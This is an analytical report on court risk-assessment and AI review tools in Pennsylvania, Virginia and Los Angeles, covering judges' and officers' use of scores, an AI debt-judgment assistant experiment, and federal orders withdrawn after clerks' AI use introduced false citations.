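In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission, which writes the guidelines judges consult, to adopt a risk assessment tool. The commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019 and held 19 public hearings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*. The tool took effect in July 2020. The commission wanted it to help judges identify people who might suit an alternative sentence, such as a boot camp or a programme combining treatment with supervision.

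The software assigns points for a person's age, sex, previous convictions, juvenile record and current offences. Being under 21 adds five points, being over 49 adds none, and men get one point more than women. The total runs from 0 to 18 and indicates how likely the person is to be convicted of a new offence committed within three years. The commission developed the scale from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*.

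The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* divide the scores into three bands:

| Score | Band | Share of people | Note on the sentencing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low risk | About 18% | "Additional Information Recommended" |
| 5–11 | Typical risk | About 78% | No recommendation |
| 12–18 | High risk | About 4% | "Additional Information Recommended" |

Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the form does not show the judge the score or the risk band, so low-risk and high-risk people get the same note. Based on the shares above, about four in five notes concern low-risk people, but a judge could easily assume that most concern high-risk people. One judge told Pruss that the note might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant is, because people know the instrument as the risk tool.

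The extra information is usually a pre-sentence investigation report, which describes the offence and the defendant's background. Judges had been ordering these reports in fewer than a third of cases, and the reports rarely covered the problems that treatment might address. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, courts must use the tool, but its recommendation is only advisory. Judges must consider any extra information they receive. In every case with a note, the form must record whether the judge received and considered extra information, so the commission can easily monitor how judges respond.

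The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group, said the tool's high-risk label was right only about half the time, "no better than a coin toss". A 2019 review by students at Carnegie Mellon University similarly found that 48% of people with a high-risk prediction did not reoffend. But the label was still better than chance, because only about a third of the whole sample reoffended, so labelling people high-risk at random would have been right about a third of the time. Before adopting the tool, the commission raised the high-risk threshold from 10 points to 12 to make the label more accurate. The change also cut the high-risk group from about 16% of people to less than 5%, which reduced the number of reports the tool would recommend.

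### Extra reports without extra staff

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), the last of the five proposals, estimated that the tool would recommend about 9,750 full assessments a year. The commission expected total assessments to rise by only 11% in counties that already assessed people after sentencing to plan their supervision, because those counties could do those assessments earlier. The increase apparently comes from the roughly 1,000 people a year who go to state prison, whom county staff would not otherwise assess.

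The real burden could have been larger than the estimate, which counts assessments rather than hours and assumes that counties would have assessed nearly everyone else anyway. Doing the assessments earlier also puts staff under a deadline, since the defendant may be in jail until the assessment is ready. Pruss reports that the association of county probation chiefs called the tool "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources" for departments that were already overwhelmed.

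The commission asked the public whether it should tie the tool's introduction to funding for the assessments. The version it adopted in September 2019 dropped the plan for full assessments by probation officers, whom the ACLU described as overworked and under-staffed, and instead recommended unspecified "additional information". This may have reduced the expected work, but the state still gave probation departments no money for extra reports. The regulation only encourages courts to work out how to prepare them.

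One probation officer told Pruss that the tool was "another unfunded mandate", meaning a legal duty without money for the staff who must carry it out. This is only partly true, because the state required courts to use the tool but let judges ignore its recommendation, so the extra reports were never compulsory. Because the software adds the note automatically, a court could appear to comply even if no judge read it.

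### Why judges ignored the note

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, three probation officers and four current or former members of the commission's staff. Her paper gives the total as 23, but these groups add up to 22. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Another judge did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

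Only 17% of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. She probably underestimated how many judges ignored the tool, because judges interested in risk assessment were more likely to agree to an interview, and some refused because they knew nothing about the tool. The commission's own early analysis also found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. The tool arrived in the first months of the pandemic, which complicates any before-and-after comparison, but the result fits what the judges said.

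Pruss attributes this to how the courts and the commission were organised. One cause was county habits. Some judges ordered a report in every trial case, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous, the reports contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant. A note recommending a report makes no difference to judges who always order one or who see no value in them.

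The commission had also removed the parts of the tool that judges might have found informative. An earlier version showed judges a person's score and how it compared with other people's, but after years of objections about racial bias and the labelling of defendants, the commission kept only the note. Five judges called the tool "useless" or "worthless". More than half wanted something different, such as evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending.

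Pruss's other explanation is poor communication. Several judges asked her to show them where on the form the note appeared, and all but two misunderstood some aspect of the tool. The commission had promised six months of training, but staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed their information campaign. Judicial training also had wider problems; for example, one judge was attending an online training session while talking to Pruss.

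Distrust of the tool played a smaller part. About half of the judges worried that it ignored a defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias, but these concerns usually came up later in the interviews. Most judges supported risk assessment in some form. One enthusiast liked the commission's tool but preferred the more detailed assessment that the county's probation department already used, calling it "shinier and faster".

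### How much of this was due to resources?

Reading the note takes a few seconds, so a lack of time in the courtroom does not explain why judges ignored the tool. Resources mattered more at the next step, getting a report, which could take 60 days or longer. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Many low-risk defendants face short sentences, so waiting for a report could add more jail time than the report saved. With more probation staff, counties might have produced reports faster and removed this objection.

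However, money for extra reports would probably not have changed many sentences. Judges said that reports had never dramatically changed their minds, even in counties where the reports included a detailed risk assessment. More staff might have produced better reports, but Pruss did not compare well-funded probation departments with poorly funded ones. The shortage gave judges one more reason to ignore a note that most of them already considered unhelpful.

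By ignoring the tool, judges also spared probation staff extra work. One officer had feared "a flood of cases" and was relieved that it never came, because the department could not have handled it. Another warned that heavy use of the tool would slow an already backlogged sentencing process. Because the extra cases never came, the interviews cannot show how staff would have coped with thousands more requests, or whether they would have written thinner reports to keep up.

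Pruss argues that states should abandon risk tools, because they use scarce resources without showing benefits, and adopt measures such as abolishing cash bail instead. Pennsylvania's tool fits her argument, since it took nearly a decade to develop and changed little. But Pruss gives no figures for its cost, and a tool that gave judges information they wanted might do better. She also says she regularly takes part in campaigns against such technology. Her finding that judges ignored the tool is better supported, because the commission's data agree with it.

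### The Pennsylvania tool today

The instrument remains in place. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing still lists it on its *risk assessment* page, and the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* still requires one. LegiScan's *PA SB474* (2019) shows that a bill to repeal that requirement died after its referral to a committee.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing must publish an analysis of the tool's impact after its first year and revalidate the tool every three years by testing again whether its scores predict reoffending. The commission's *reports and publications* page lists one such revalidation. A revalidation alone does not show whether the tool is useful in court, because the scores can predict reoffending well even if no judge reads the note.

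Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, describe the tool as a guide to which cases need further evaluation. But they analyse public testimony about its development rather than judges' behaviour, so the evidence that judges ignore the tool still comes mainly from its first few years.

### From the jail interview to the recommendation in Virginia

Virginia's tool helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and most of the work comes before there is a score. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied how pretrial officers produce the score. All 35 of the state's pretrial agencies use the same tool and database under one state department, so differences between offices are unlikely to come from the software.

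Riley first interviewed 26 pretrial supervisors and data analysts in 11 states by video. Riley then interviewed 48 people in Virginia, mostly pretrial officers and supervisors but also 16 public defenders and one judge, and visited eight jurisdictions. The visits included shadowing officers, watching bail hearings and going to two jails.

A Virginia score passes through several hands before it reaches the judge:

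1. A correctional officer, who works for the jail, brings the defendant to a secure place for an interview with a pretrial officer.
2. The pretrial officer uses the interview and official records to fill in risk factors such as employment and history of drug abuse. Each factor carries points.
3. The total determines the defendant's risk level.
4. A decision framework called the Praxis combines the risk level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention.
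5. The pretrial officer accepts or overrides the recommendation and prepares a report for the court.

Judges and prosecutors can see the report before the hearing, but Riley does not say whether defence lawyers can. If defence lawyers first see it at the hearing, they have little time to find a mistake, although Robson's research in New Jersey suggests that their challenges can influence how judges use a score.

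### When there is no interview

A defendant gets no score without an interview. Officers in one jurisdiction told Riley that jail staff sometimes failed to offer one. The officers suspected that staff made up refusals to avoid arranging the meeting. At other times, staff asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the pretrial agency without explaining what the agency did, and a person who has just been arrested may well say no to that.

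A judge may then hold a missing score against the defendant, taking it as a sign that the person would not cooperate. One public defender said that a note saying so "is used against the client", although declining to talk to an officer has nothing to do with whether someone will return to court. Even a judge who reads the whole file carefully cannot tell that nobody offered the defendant an interview.

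One pretrial manager tried to work with the local sheriff to solve the problem but decided that little could be done. The sheriff's office was far from the jail, so supervisors could not watch daily operations, and nobody monitored what staff said to defendants. Pretrial officers also depend on jail staff for access to every defendant, which gives them a reason to avoid conflict.

The evidence for false refusals is second-hand. The officers did not see the conversations they were suspicious about, and Riley's list of people interviewed in Virginia does not include correctional officers. Riley also does not count the refusals. Jail staff may avoid work even when the jail has enough employees, so the accusation does not prove that a staff shortage was responsible. An agency could test the accusation by asking a sample of defendants whether they had really refused, and test the effect of staffing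 by comparing refusal rates on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts.

### Different officers, different answers

Officers who do get an interview may still score the same answers differently. One officer told Riley that a defendant who worked 20 hours a week counted as employed, even without paying tax on the income. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded "odd jobs". Whether a defendant who worked 25 hours a week counted as employed could therefore depend on which officer did the interview.

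The state manual lists previous treatment as an example of past drug abuse but sets no limit on how long ago it took place. One officer looked for firm evidence, such as a drug conviction or a positive test. Another relied on conversation and asked follow-up questions, because "a while" can mean two or three years to an officer and three days to someone with an addiction.

Clearer definitions would settle some of these differences at little cost. Riley did not measure whether busy officers were less consistent than others. But asking follow-up questions and confirming the answers takes time, so an officer with many interviews has a reason to accept the first answer.

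A shortage can therefore weaken oversight even when judges do not defer to a tool. If a hurried officer records the wrong answer, a judge who weighs the score carefully may still rely on false information. In Pennsylvania, the wait for a report gave judges a reason to ignore the tool.

### Overrides on and off the record

Virginia allows pretrial officers to override the risk tool's recommendation if they give the court a short written reason. Under state guidelines, an officer should not override more than 15% of recommendations. One officer never overrode the tool because he or she believed that it gives the best results when people use it as designed. Another overrode it so often that the state questioned him, though it did not punish him.

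Riley uses the word "override" more broadly, to include anything an officer does to change the tool's inputs or its recommendation. Riley classifies these actions by four attributes:

- Formality is how far rules or conventions govern the action.
- Traceability is whether a record of it exists and identifies the officer.
- Observability is who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule.

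Applied to three practices that Virginia officers described, the classification looks roughly like this:

| What the officer does | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the recommendation in the state's database | Formal | Recorded with a reason | Visible to the court | The state can check it against the 15% limit |
| Writes about aggravating or mitigating facts without changing the recommendation | Less formal | Recorded in writing | Visible to the court | Does not count towards the limit |
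| Changes an answer to alter the score | Informal | The final answer is on file, but perhaps not the change | The court sees only the result | Hard to police where the definition is vague |

One officer described using the last of these practices when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention. The officer would "go back and play with" the answers on employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually did not, and when it did, the officer kept the new answer only if it seemed legitimate.

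The 15% limit is easy to monitor because the database records formal overrides. But it also gives officers a reason to express disagreement in other ways, such as written comments, which don't count toward the limit. A low override rate could therefore mean that officers accept the tool, or that they are working around it in less visible ways. To find out, the state would have to compare the recorded answers with the interviews, which takes far more staff time than counting overrides.

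Few of the officers' reasons for overriding the tool had to do with workload. Some thought that people with severe addictions were safer in jail, although the tool does not measure the risk of self-harm. Others feared blame. One officer opposed release in rape cases because the person might attack someone else, and preferred to "let the judge override me". A judge who trusts the officer's professional opinion may not realise that the officer recommended detention to pass responsibility to the judge.

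One agency took the opposite approach after prosecutors blamed its officers for unpopular recommendations. It added a disclaimer to every report that the recommendation came from the tool and did not reflect anyone's personal or professional opinion. The disclaimer protects the staff, but judges can also see from it that the agency does not vouch for the recommendation.

### Tools that need no interview

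A court can avoid the problem of missing interviews by choosing a tool that does not require an interview, such as the Public Safety Assessment. Short, ready-made tools attract agencies because they are cheap and quick to use, according to the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*. Riley found that a larger share of defendants tended to have scores when the tool needed no interview.

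Staff still have to interpret the records. One factor in the Public Safety Assessment is whether the defendant has a previous violent conviction, but states define crimes differently, so someone has to decide which local offences count as violent. In one state, some counties received finished scores from the state, some received the value of each risk factor and added up the scores themselves, and some received raw data and did everything themselves with little guidance. A pretrial manager in a rural county there complained that the state had told local offices to fill in the software's fields however made sense to them. Two defendants with the same record could therefore receive different scores in different counties.

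A small office may have nobody with the time or legal knowledge to settle such questions. Kentucky handles this by calculating its scores in state-run call centres, which makes it easier to train staff and check their work. A central office can also resolve a question about a particular offence once, instead of leaving every county to work it out.

Riley points out that centralising the scores requires closer surveillance of employees and leaves less room for an officer's judgement in unusual cases, where a statistical tool has few similar examples to draw on. Centralisation also standardises only the score. Kentucky's officers still write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct, substance use and court attendance, and the facts they choose to emphasise can persuade a judge to depart from the score.

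## Los Angeles: four minutes to review a debt judgment

The studies in Pennsylvania and Virginia relied mainly on what judges and officers said about their work. In Los Angeles, researchers reread finished debt cases and counted the mistakes the court had missed, then ran an experiment to see whether an AI tool would help people catch such mistakes. Court staff had reviewed those cases without AI, and their review was weak. The right baseline for the tool is therefore the review that staff manage in the time they have, rather than the careful reading that the law assumes.

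### Fifty-five pages in four minutes

A company that wins a default judgment for an unpaid debt can collect the money, for example from the defendant's wages. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that only 6% of defendants respond in Los Angeles debt cases. Defence lawyers in New Jersey's bail hearings could challenge a doubtful risk score, but in most debt cases nobody appears for the defendant, so court staff are the only people likely to notice a mistake.

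Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. Research attorneys spend about four minutes on each one, checking over a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. That is at most 20 seconds per requirement. Worledge and colleagues estimated the four-minute average from the weekly number of requests and the attorney hours set aside for them, so some files may get much more time than others.

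The audit and the experiment covered claims by debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts from the original lenders or from each other. A debt buyer has to prove that it owns the debt and that the amount is right, often using another company's records. The researchers and the court grouped the requirements under seven headings:

| Requirement | What the file must show | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
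| Last payment | The date of the last payment, backed by sworn evidence, and a claim filed within four years of it | Refuse if the claim is too late; otherwise amend |
| Sworn declaration | A declaration by someone with personal knowledge of the business records | Refuse |
| Ownership | Every buyer of the debt since the lender wrote it off, backed by sworn evidence | Refuse if the evidence is missing; otherwise amend |
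| Amount requested | A request no higher than the complaint | Reduce the judgment |
| Balance | The amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt, backed by sworn evidence | Amend |
| Address | The debtor's name and last address known to the lender, backed by sworn evidence | Amend |
| Agreement | A contract or account statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt | Amend |

An attorney can check the amount requested by comparing two forms. To find the date of the last payment, the attorney may have to search pages of scanned statements, then look for a sworn document that confirms it.

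### What the audit found

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. A lawyer trained law students to apply written guidelines that the team had developed with the court's judges and research attorneys. Three students read each file independently, and the team treated the majority answer on each requirement as correct.

In 4% of the cases, the court should have refused judgment altogether, for example because the debt was too old or essential evidence was missing. In another 10%, it should have awarded less money. In 32%, the plaintiff should have corrected the paperwork first. Most errors in that last group were technical, and the defendant may well have owed the money anyway.

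The researchers drew about half of the sample from all requests for judgment, whatever the outcome, so this half can show how many bad requests the court turned away, which an audit of granted cases cannot. The court had refused none of these 92 requests (the paper also gives the number as 96) on the grounds the audit covered, although six had defects that should have ruled out judgment. Those six make up most of the seven or eight disqualifying defects in the whole audit, so the usual rate is probably lower than six in 92.

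At a 4% rate, 30,000 requests would lead to about 1,200 judgments a year that the court should have refused. Because the sample contained so few defects, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, or 600 to 2,400 judgments. The estimate also assumes that claims by original lenders, which the audit left out, are defective as often as those by debt buyers. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), covered 100 granted cases. It found the same 4% rate of disqualifying defects, but found judgments that were too high in only 4% of cases.

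Some of the errors depend on interpretation. Before the majority vote, pairs of students disagreed about the last payment in 12% of cases, even though they had detailed guidelines and didn't have to finish in four minutes. The guidelines also reflect what the court was checking in September 2025, after plaintiffs had filed all of these cases, and may be stricter than the instructions attorneys had at the time.

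The audit does not prove that the shortage of time caused the mistakes, because it did not compare hurried reviews with slower ones. The court's attorneys also lacked the explicit checklist that the students used. But the students took 14.1 minutes per file on average, and it's hard to see how anyone could do the same work in the four minutes the attorneys had.

### What slower review would cost

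California measures court workload in staff minutes. In the Judicial Council of California's *Update of the Resource Assessment Study Model and Workload Formula* (2025), one full-time employee has 1,632.75 hours a year for case work. On that basis, reviewing 30,000 requests would take:

| Method of review | Minutes per file | Hours per year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current average | 4 | 2,000 | 1.2 |
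| One reader at the students' pace | 14.1 | 7,050 | 4.3 |
| Three readers, as in the audit | 42.3 | 21,150 | 13.0 |

Moving from the first method to the second would take about three more people. Worledge and colleagues report that the court is considering giving this work to law clerks. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County's job advertisement *Law Clerk* offers a salary of about $89,000 to $94,000 a year. At that salary, three more clerks would cost just under $300,000 a year before benefits. That is slightly less than the court's contract for its separate pilot of Learned Hand's drafting software, and under 0.03% of the $1.075 billion in the court's *Adopted Budget Fiscal Year 2025-2026*. Experienced clerks would probably also work faster than the students did.

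So a lack of money does not fully explain the four minutes. The court could afford three clerks if it put this task ahead of others, but there is a similar case for putting more staff on many other tasks. In its latest figures, the state allows 203 staff minutes for an average limited civil case, the category for smaller claims. That time covers everything from opening the file to work after the judgment, and the average includes contested cases that take far longer than a default. Four minutes of legal checking is about 2% of the total. The court could not lengthen every other step in the same way.

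Demand is also rising. Ricardo Ocampo, the court's assistant presiding judge, said civil filings had grown from 170,000 in 2022 to 295,000 in 2025 and could reach about 355,000 in 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judges warn of mounting strain on California courts at defense counsel seminar*. If debt requests grew at the rate projected for civil filings in 2026 and attorney hours stayed the same, four minutes per file would shrink to about three minutes and 20 seconds within a year.

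The audit gave the court an estimate of its own error rate and took much less staff time than reviewing every file more slowly would. Three readings of 188 files at 14.1 minutes each come to about 133 hours, or 8% of one employee's year, although developing the guidelines took additional work.

### How the Default Assistant finds its evidence

Overload was a stated reason for building the tool. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes many high-volume courts as overwhelmed, and says the Los Angeles court gave Stanford unusual access to its data and employees. One aim of the partnership was to help staff verify default requests more quickly. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) reports that David Engstrom, the Stanford law professor who co-leads the centre behind the project, considers courts' limited technical capacity an obstacle to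 building their own tools. Los Angeles had a university partner and a technology department with 247 budgeted positions, both of which a small court with the same backlog would lack.

The Default Assistant works through a case in several steps:

1. Text-recognition software converts the file, including scanned pages, into text while preserving tables and headings.
2. The tool divides the text by page and converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which makes it possible to search by subject as well as by exact words.
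3. For each legal question, it retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages.
4. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables that it needs to answer the question.
5. A separate program looks for each passage in the original file. It replaces the model's copy with the exact text and discards any passage that it cannot find.
6. The model receives only the passages that survived this test and recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

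A file fails a requirement if it fails any of that requirement's questions. For the date of the last payment, the tool might quote the sentence in the complaint that gives it. The attorney can click on the citation to see that sentence highlighted on the original page, then decide whether to accept the recommendation.

The Default Assistant finds and checks evidence before writing its answer, whereas most citation tools add sources while the model writes or afterwards. This makes an invented quotation very unlikely, but the tool could still misinterpret a genuine quotation or miss a page that contradicts it. Worledge and colleagues found that the search rarely missed relevant pages, but they checked this on only 20 cases, the same ones they used to develop the tool.

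Citations help most when the tool recommends "Satisfied", because one passage may be enough to confirm the answer. If it recommends "Not Satisfied" because it found no evidence, there may be nothing to quote, and the attorney has to search the file to be sure. When a "Satisfied" recommendation is wrong, the quotation will be real and may look convincing, but the attorney won't be shown the page that undermines it.

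Earlier experiments support showing people the evidence itself. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations of an AI system's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes, but explanations that pointed to checkable evidence could reduce the problem. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the students' working time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work.

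The researchers also tested whether a defendant's name affected the tool's accuracy. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, changing the name to suggest different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. They did not test the effect of addresses or spending patterns, which can also reveal a person's background.

### The experiment with law students

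Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session, which began with 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to review cases with or without the Default Assistant, in separate rooms. Both groups had the same checklist and files. Each student received 12 randomly selected cases, none of which the researchers had used to build the tool. Students had up to ten minutes per case. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

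The results cover 204 reviews per group, or 408 in total. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each should have produced 792, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%. Both differences are far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

| Requirement | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Tool alone | Time saved |
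|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Ownership | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount only for the first three requirements. All three involve searching many pages for a fact that is easy to confirm once found. The time savings for ownership and agreement could be due to chance. Working out who owned a debt after several sales takes reasoning as well as searching, so a quotation answers less of the question.

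These averages don't show whether the tool helped students stop bad judgments, because most files met most requirements. For that, the reviews of defective files matter more:

| What the court should have done | Reviews of defective files | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool | Valid files accepted without the tool | Valid files accepted with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 82% | 91% |
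| Reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 | 93% | 91% |
| Require an amendment | 44 | 38 | 39 | 69% | 82% |

For the most serious defects, the tool's advantage was a single review. The gain for excessive amounts looks much larger, but Worledge and colleagues warn that it reflects only one or two cases. Their percentages imply six more reviews, a discrepancy that may have arisen because several students read some of the same files.

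Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Without the tool, students wrongly found a fault that needed an amendment in 31% of the files that had none, compared with 18% with the tool. Fewer false alarms mainly benefit debt buyers with valid claims, but they also save the court from reviewing needlessly amended requests. The Los Angeles court refused almost nothing in the audit, however, so it has few false alarms to eliminate and may not get this part of the improvement.

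### Over-reliance and unnecessary overrides

Worledge and colleagues found a few cases of over-reliance for most requirements, so citations did not prevent it entirely. But students with the tool corrected more than half of its mistakes, and they gained more accuracy by accepting its correct advice than they lost through over-reliance.

The students also rejected correct recommendations. Across all requirements, the tool alone was right about 93% of the time, so it made roughly 100 wrong recommendations in the 204 reviews. Correcting more than half of these without making new mistakes would have left fewer than 50 errors, but about 90 remained. The students must have wrongly overruled the tool around 40 times or more.

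As a result, students with the tool were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, a difference that is not statistically significant. For the amount requested, they were slightly less accurate than the tool. An administrator would need more evidence than this to justify spending less on human review, because an average across requirements gives an address error the same weight as an expired debt, and the data do not show which kinds of mistakes the students corrected.

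Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Reviewers would then see wrong recommendations less often and might find it harder to stay alert. The experiment used one version of the tool for one session, so it provides no evidence on that trade-off.

### What might change in a real court

The students were new to debt cases, while court attorneys often have months of experience and feedback from judges. Experienced attorneys might gain less from the tool because they already know where to look, or more because they would recognise its mistakes sooner. If the court gives the work to recent law graduates, the students will be more like the people doing the reviews.

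The ten-minute limit also overstates how long the students spent on each file. Their recorded times add up to about 5.8 minutes per file without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it, so even with the tool, the average student took slightly longer than the court's attorneys do now. With a strict four-minute limit, reviewers without the tool might leave more of the file unread, which would make the tool look more valuable. But reviewers with the tool would also have less time to open its citations. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the time saving could disappear if both groups used all the time available.

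The checklist may matter as much as the AI. Students without the tool caught eight of 11 disqualifying defects, while the court had caught none of six. These were different sets of reviews and the numbers are small, but the gap between the court and these students is far larger than the gap between the two groups of students. The students had a question for every requirement, somewhat more time, and training that included examples of unacceptable cases, and they knew they were being studied. A court could adopt the checklist without buying software, but the experiment cannot show how much the checklist alone would help because both groups had one.

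The closer attention also led unaided students to reject many valid files. An equally cautious court would catch more unlawful judgments, but it would also send more valid requests back to plaintiffs, and its staff would have to review them again.

The people who built the tool also ran the test, and they divided the law into the same questions for the tool, the students and the answer key. This makes the comparison consistent, but it favours a tool designed around those questions. A judge who reads a requirement differently might disagree with both the tool and the answer key. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, which would require changing the software as well as giving staff new instructions.

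The audit estimates how often a short-staffed court makes mistakes without the tool, and the experiment compares review with and without it under easier conditions. Nobody has yet measured the errors that remain when court attorneys use the tool at their normal pace. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could measure these errors if independent readers recheck a sample of the decisions. It could also show whether attorneys become careless with the tool or lose patience with it over time, which a four-hour session could not.

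### Two illustrations: who gets the saved time?

If the court's attorneys saved the same 25.9% of their time as the students, review would take about three minutes per file instead of four, freeing 518 of the 2,000 hours a year. The following scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts.

**Illustration 1. The attorneys keep the time.** The court leaves its staffing unchanged and uses the 518 hours for closer review. That would be enough time to read about 2,200 files in full, or 7% of the total, at 14 minutes each. The attorneys could choose files in which the tool had found a possible disqualifying defect, along with some it had passed, to check for defects it missed. A yearly audit the size of the Stanford one would take about a quarter of the hours.

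Karin Schwartz, a California judge, argues in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026) that spending less time comparing documents could allow "more meaningful judicial review" of questions that need judgement.

Catching more errors also creates work. If the court sent back every file that needed an amendment, 32% of 30,000 requests would return for a second review. At three minutes each, those 9,600 files would take about 470 hours, nearly all the time the tool had saved. The court could overlook minor errors or try to prevent them. Schwartz suggests a tool that lawyers would use to check a default request before filing it, which would shift some of the checking from the court to the companies asking for judgment.

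In the second illustration, the court cuts the 518 hours, about a third of one full-time post, from its budget. This leaves attorneys three minutes per file, and they can't keep up without the tool. They have no time for a proper search when the tool is unavailable or a file is confusing, and accepting the tool's recommendation is the easiest way to finish. The court might still issue fewer wrong judgments than it does today, since the tool would point out defects that attorneys now miss. But attorneys would check files less thoroughly, and a fault in the tool would affect every file of the same kind. Schwartz warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge.

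California's funding formula could produce this result without anyone deciding to weaken review. The formula uses the average staff minutes for each type of case to estimate how many employees each court needs, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Trial Court Budget* (2026). The Judicial Council of California's *Resource Assessment Study (RAS)* (2024) explains that the state remeasures these minutes roughly every five years, partly to account for new technology. Legal research attorneys record their time in these studies, and Los Angeles took part in the latest one. If a tool shortens their work, a later study will find that the cases need fewer staff.

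The effect would be slow and small at first. One minute is about 0.5% of the 203 minutes for a limited civil case, and the state uses the median of the courts it studies, so a change in Los Angeles alone would hardly change the figure. If many courts adopted similar tools, they could all lose the time they had saved.

A budget crisis could have a faster effect. The court announced staff cuts when California faced a $46.8 billion deficit, according to the Daily Journal's *Facing smaller budget LA court announces force reduction*. In the next crisis, a unit that had just become 26% faster would be an obvious place to look for savings.

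Growth in filings could use up the time saved even if the court cut no posts. At three minutes per file, the current 2,000 hours would cover about 40,500 requests, 35% more than now. Los Angeles civil filings grew by about 20% a year between 2022 and 2025. If debt requests grew at that rate, they would use up the saving in less than two years.

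## Court orders issued without checking the citations

The Los Angeles audit counted the defects that court staff missed in a sample of debt cases. Nobody appears to have audited court rulings for AI-written errors in the same way, so the evidence comes from individual orders in which a lawyer or a higher court noticed something false. The letters and opinions that followed often show which check failed.

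### Two federal drafts that skipped review

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later a lawyer for the company wrote to him about errors in the opinion, without mentioning AI. The opinion misstated the outcomes and holdings of three earlier cases, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

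Neals explained the errors in October, after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about them. According to Neals (2025), a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, which broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool whose results the clerks verified, but this early draft went onto the public docket by mistake before any of that review.

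Neals withdrew the opinion. In late August he issued a corrected one with the same result, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports. He had told staff in person not to use generative AI. He then put the ban in writing and strengthened the review process.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a similarly flawed temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, on 20 July 2025. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had no involvement in the case, according to MeriTalk. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it from information on the docket. The defendants asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. A citation check would not have caught the references to the four declarations, because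 that required comparing the draft with the case file.

Wingate (2025) also said that an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review. He now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of the cited cases. Staff will find out that a case does not exist when they try to print it, but a clerk still has to read each printout to check that the draft describes the case correctly.

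Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft reached the docket or whether he had read it himself. Their letters describe the failure in almost identical sentences, so they are weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. In a news report copied by the AI Incident Database, a law professor asked whether judges regularly publish drafts. Former federal judge Shira Scheindlin said in the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* that the judge is responsible for the final opinion, however talented the clerks are.

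### Why lawyers write court orders

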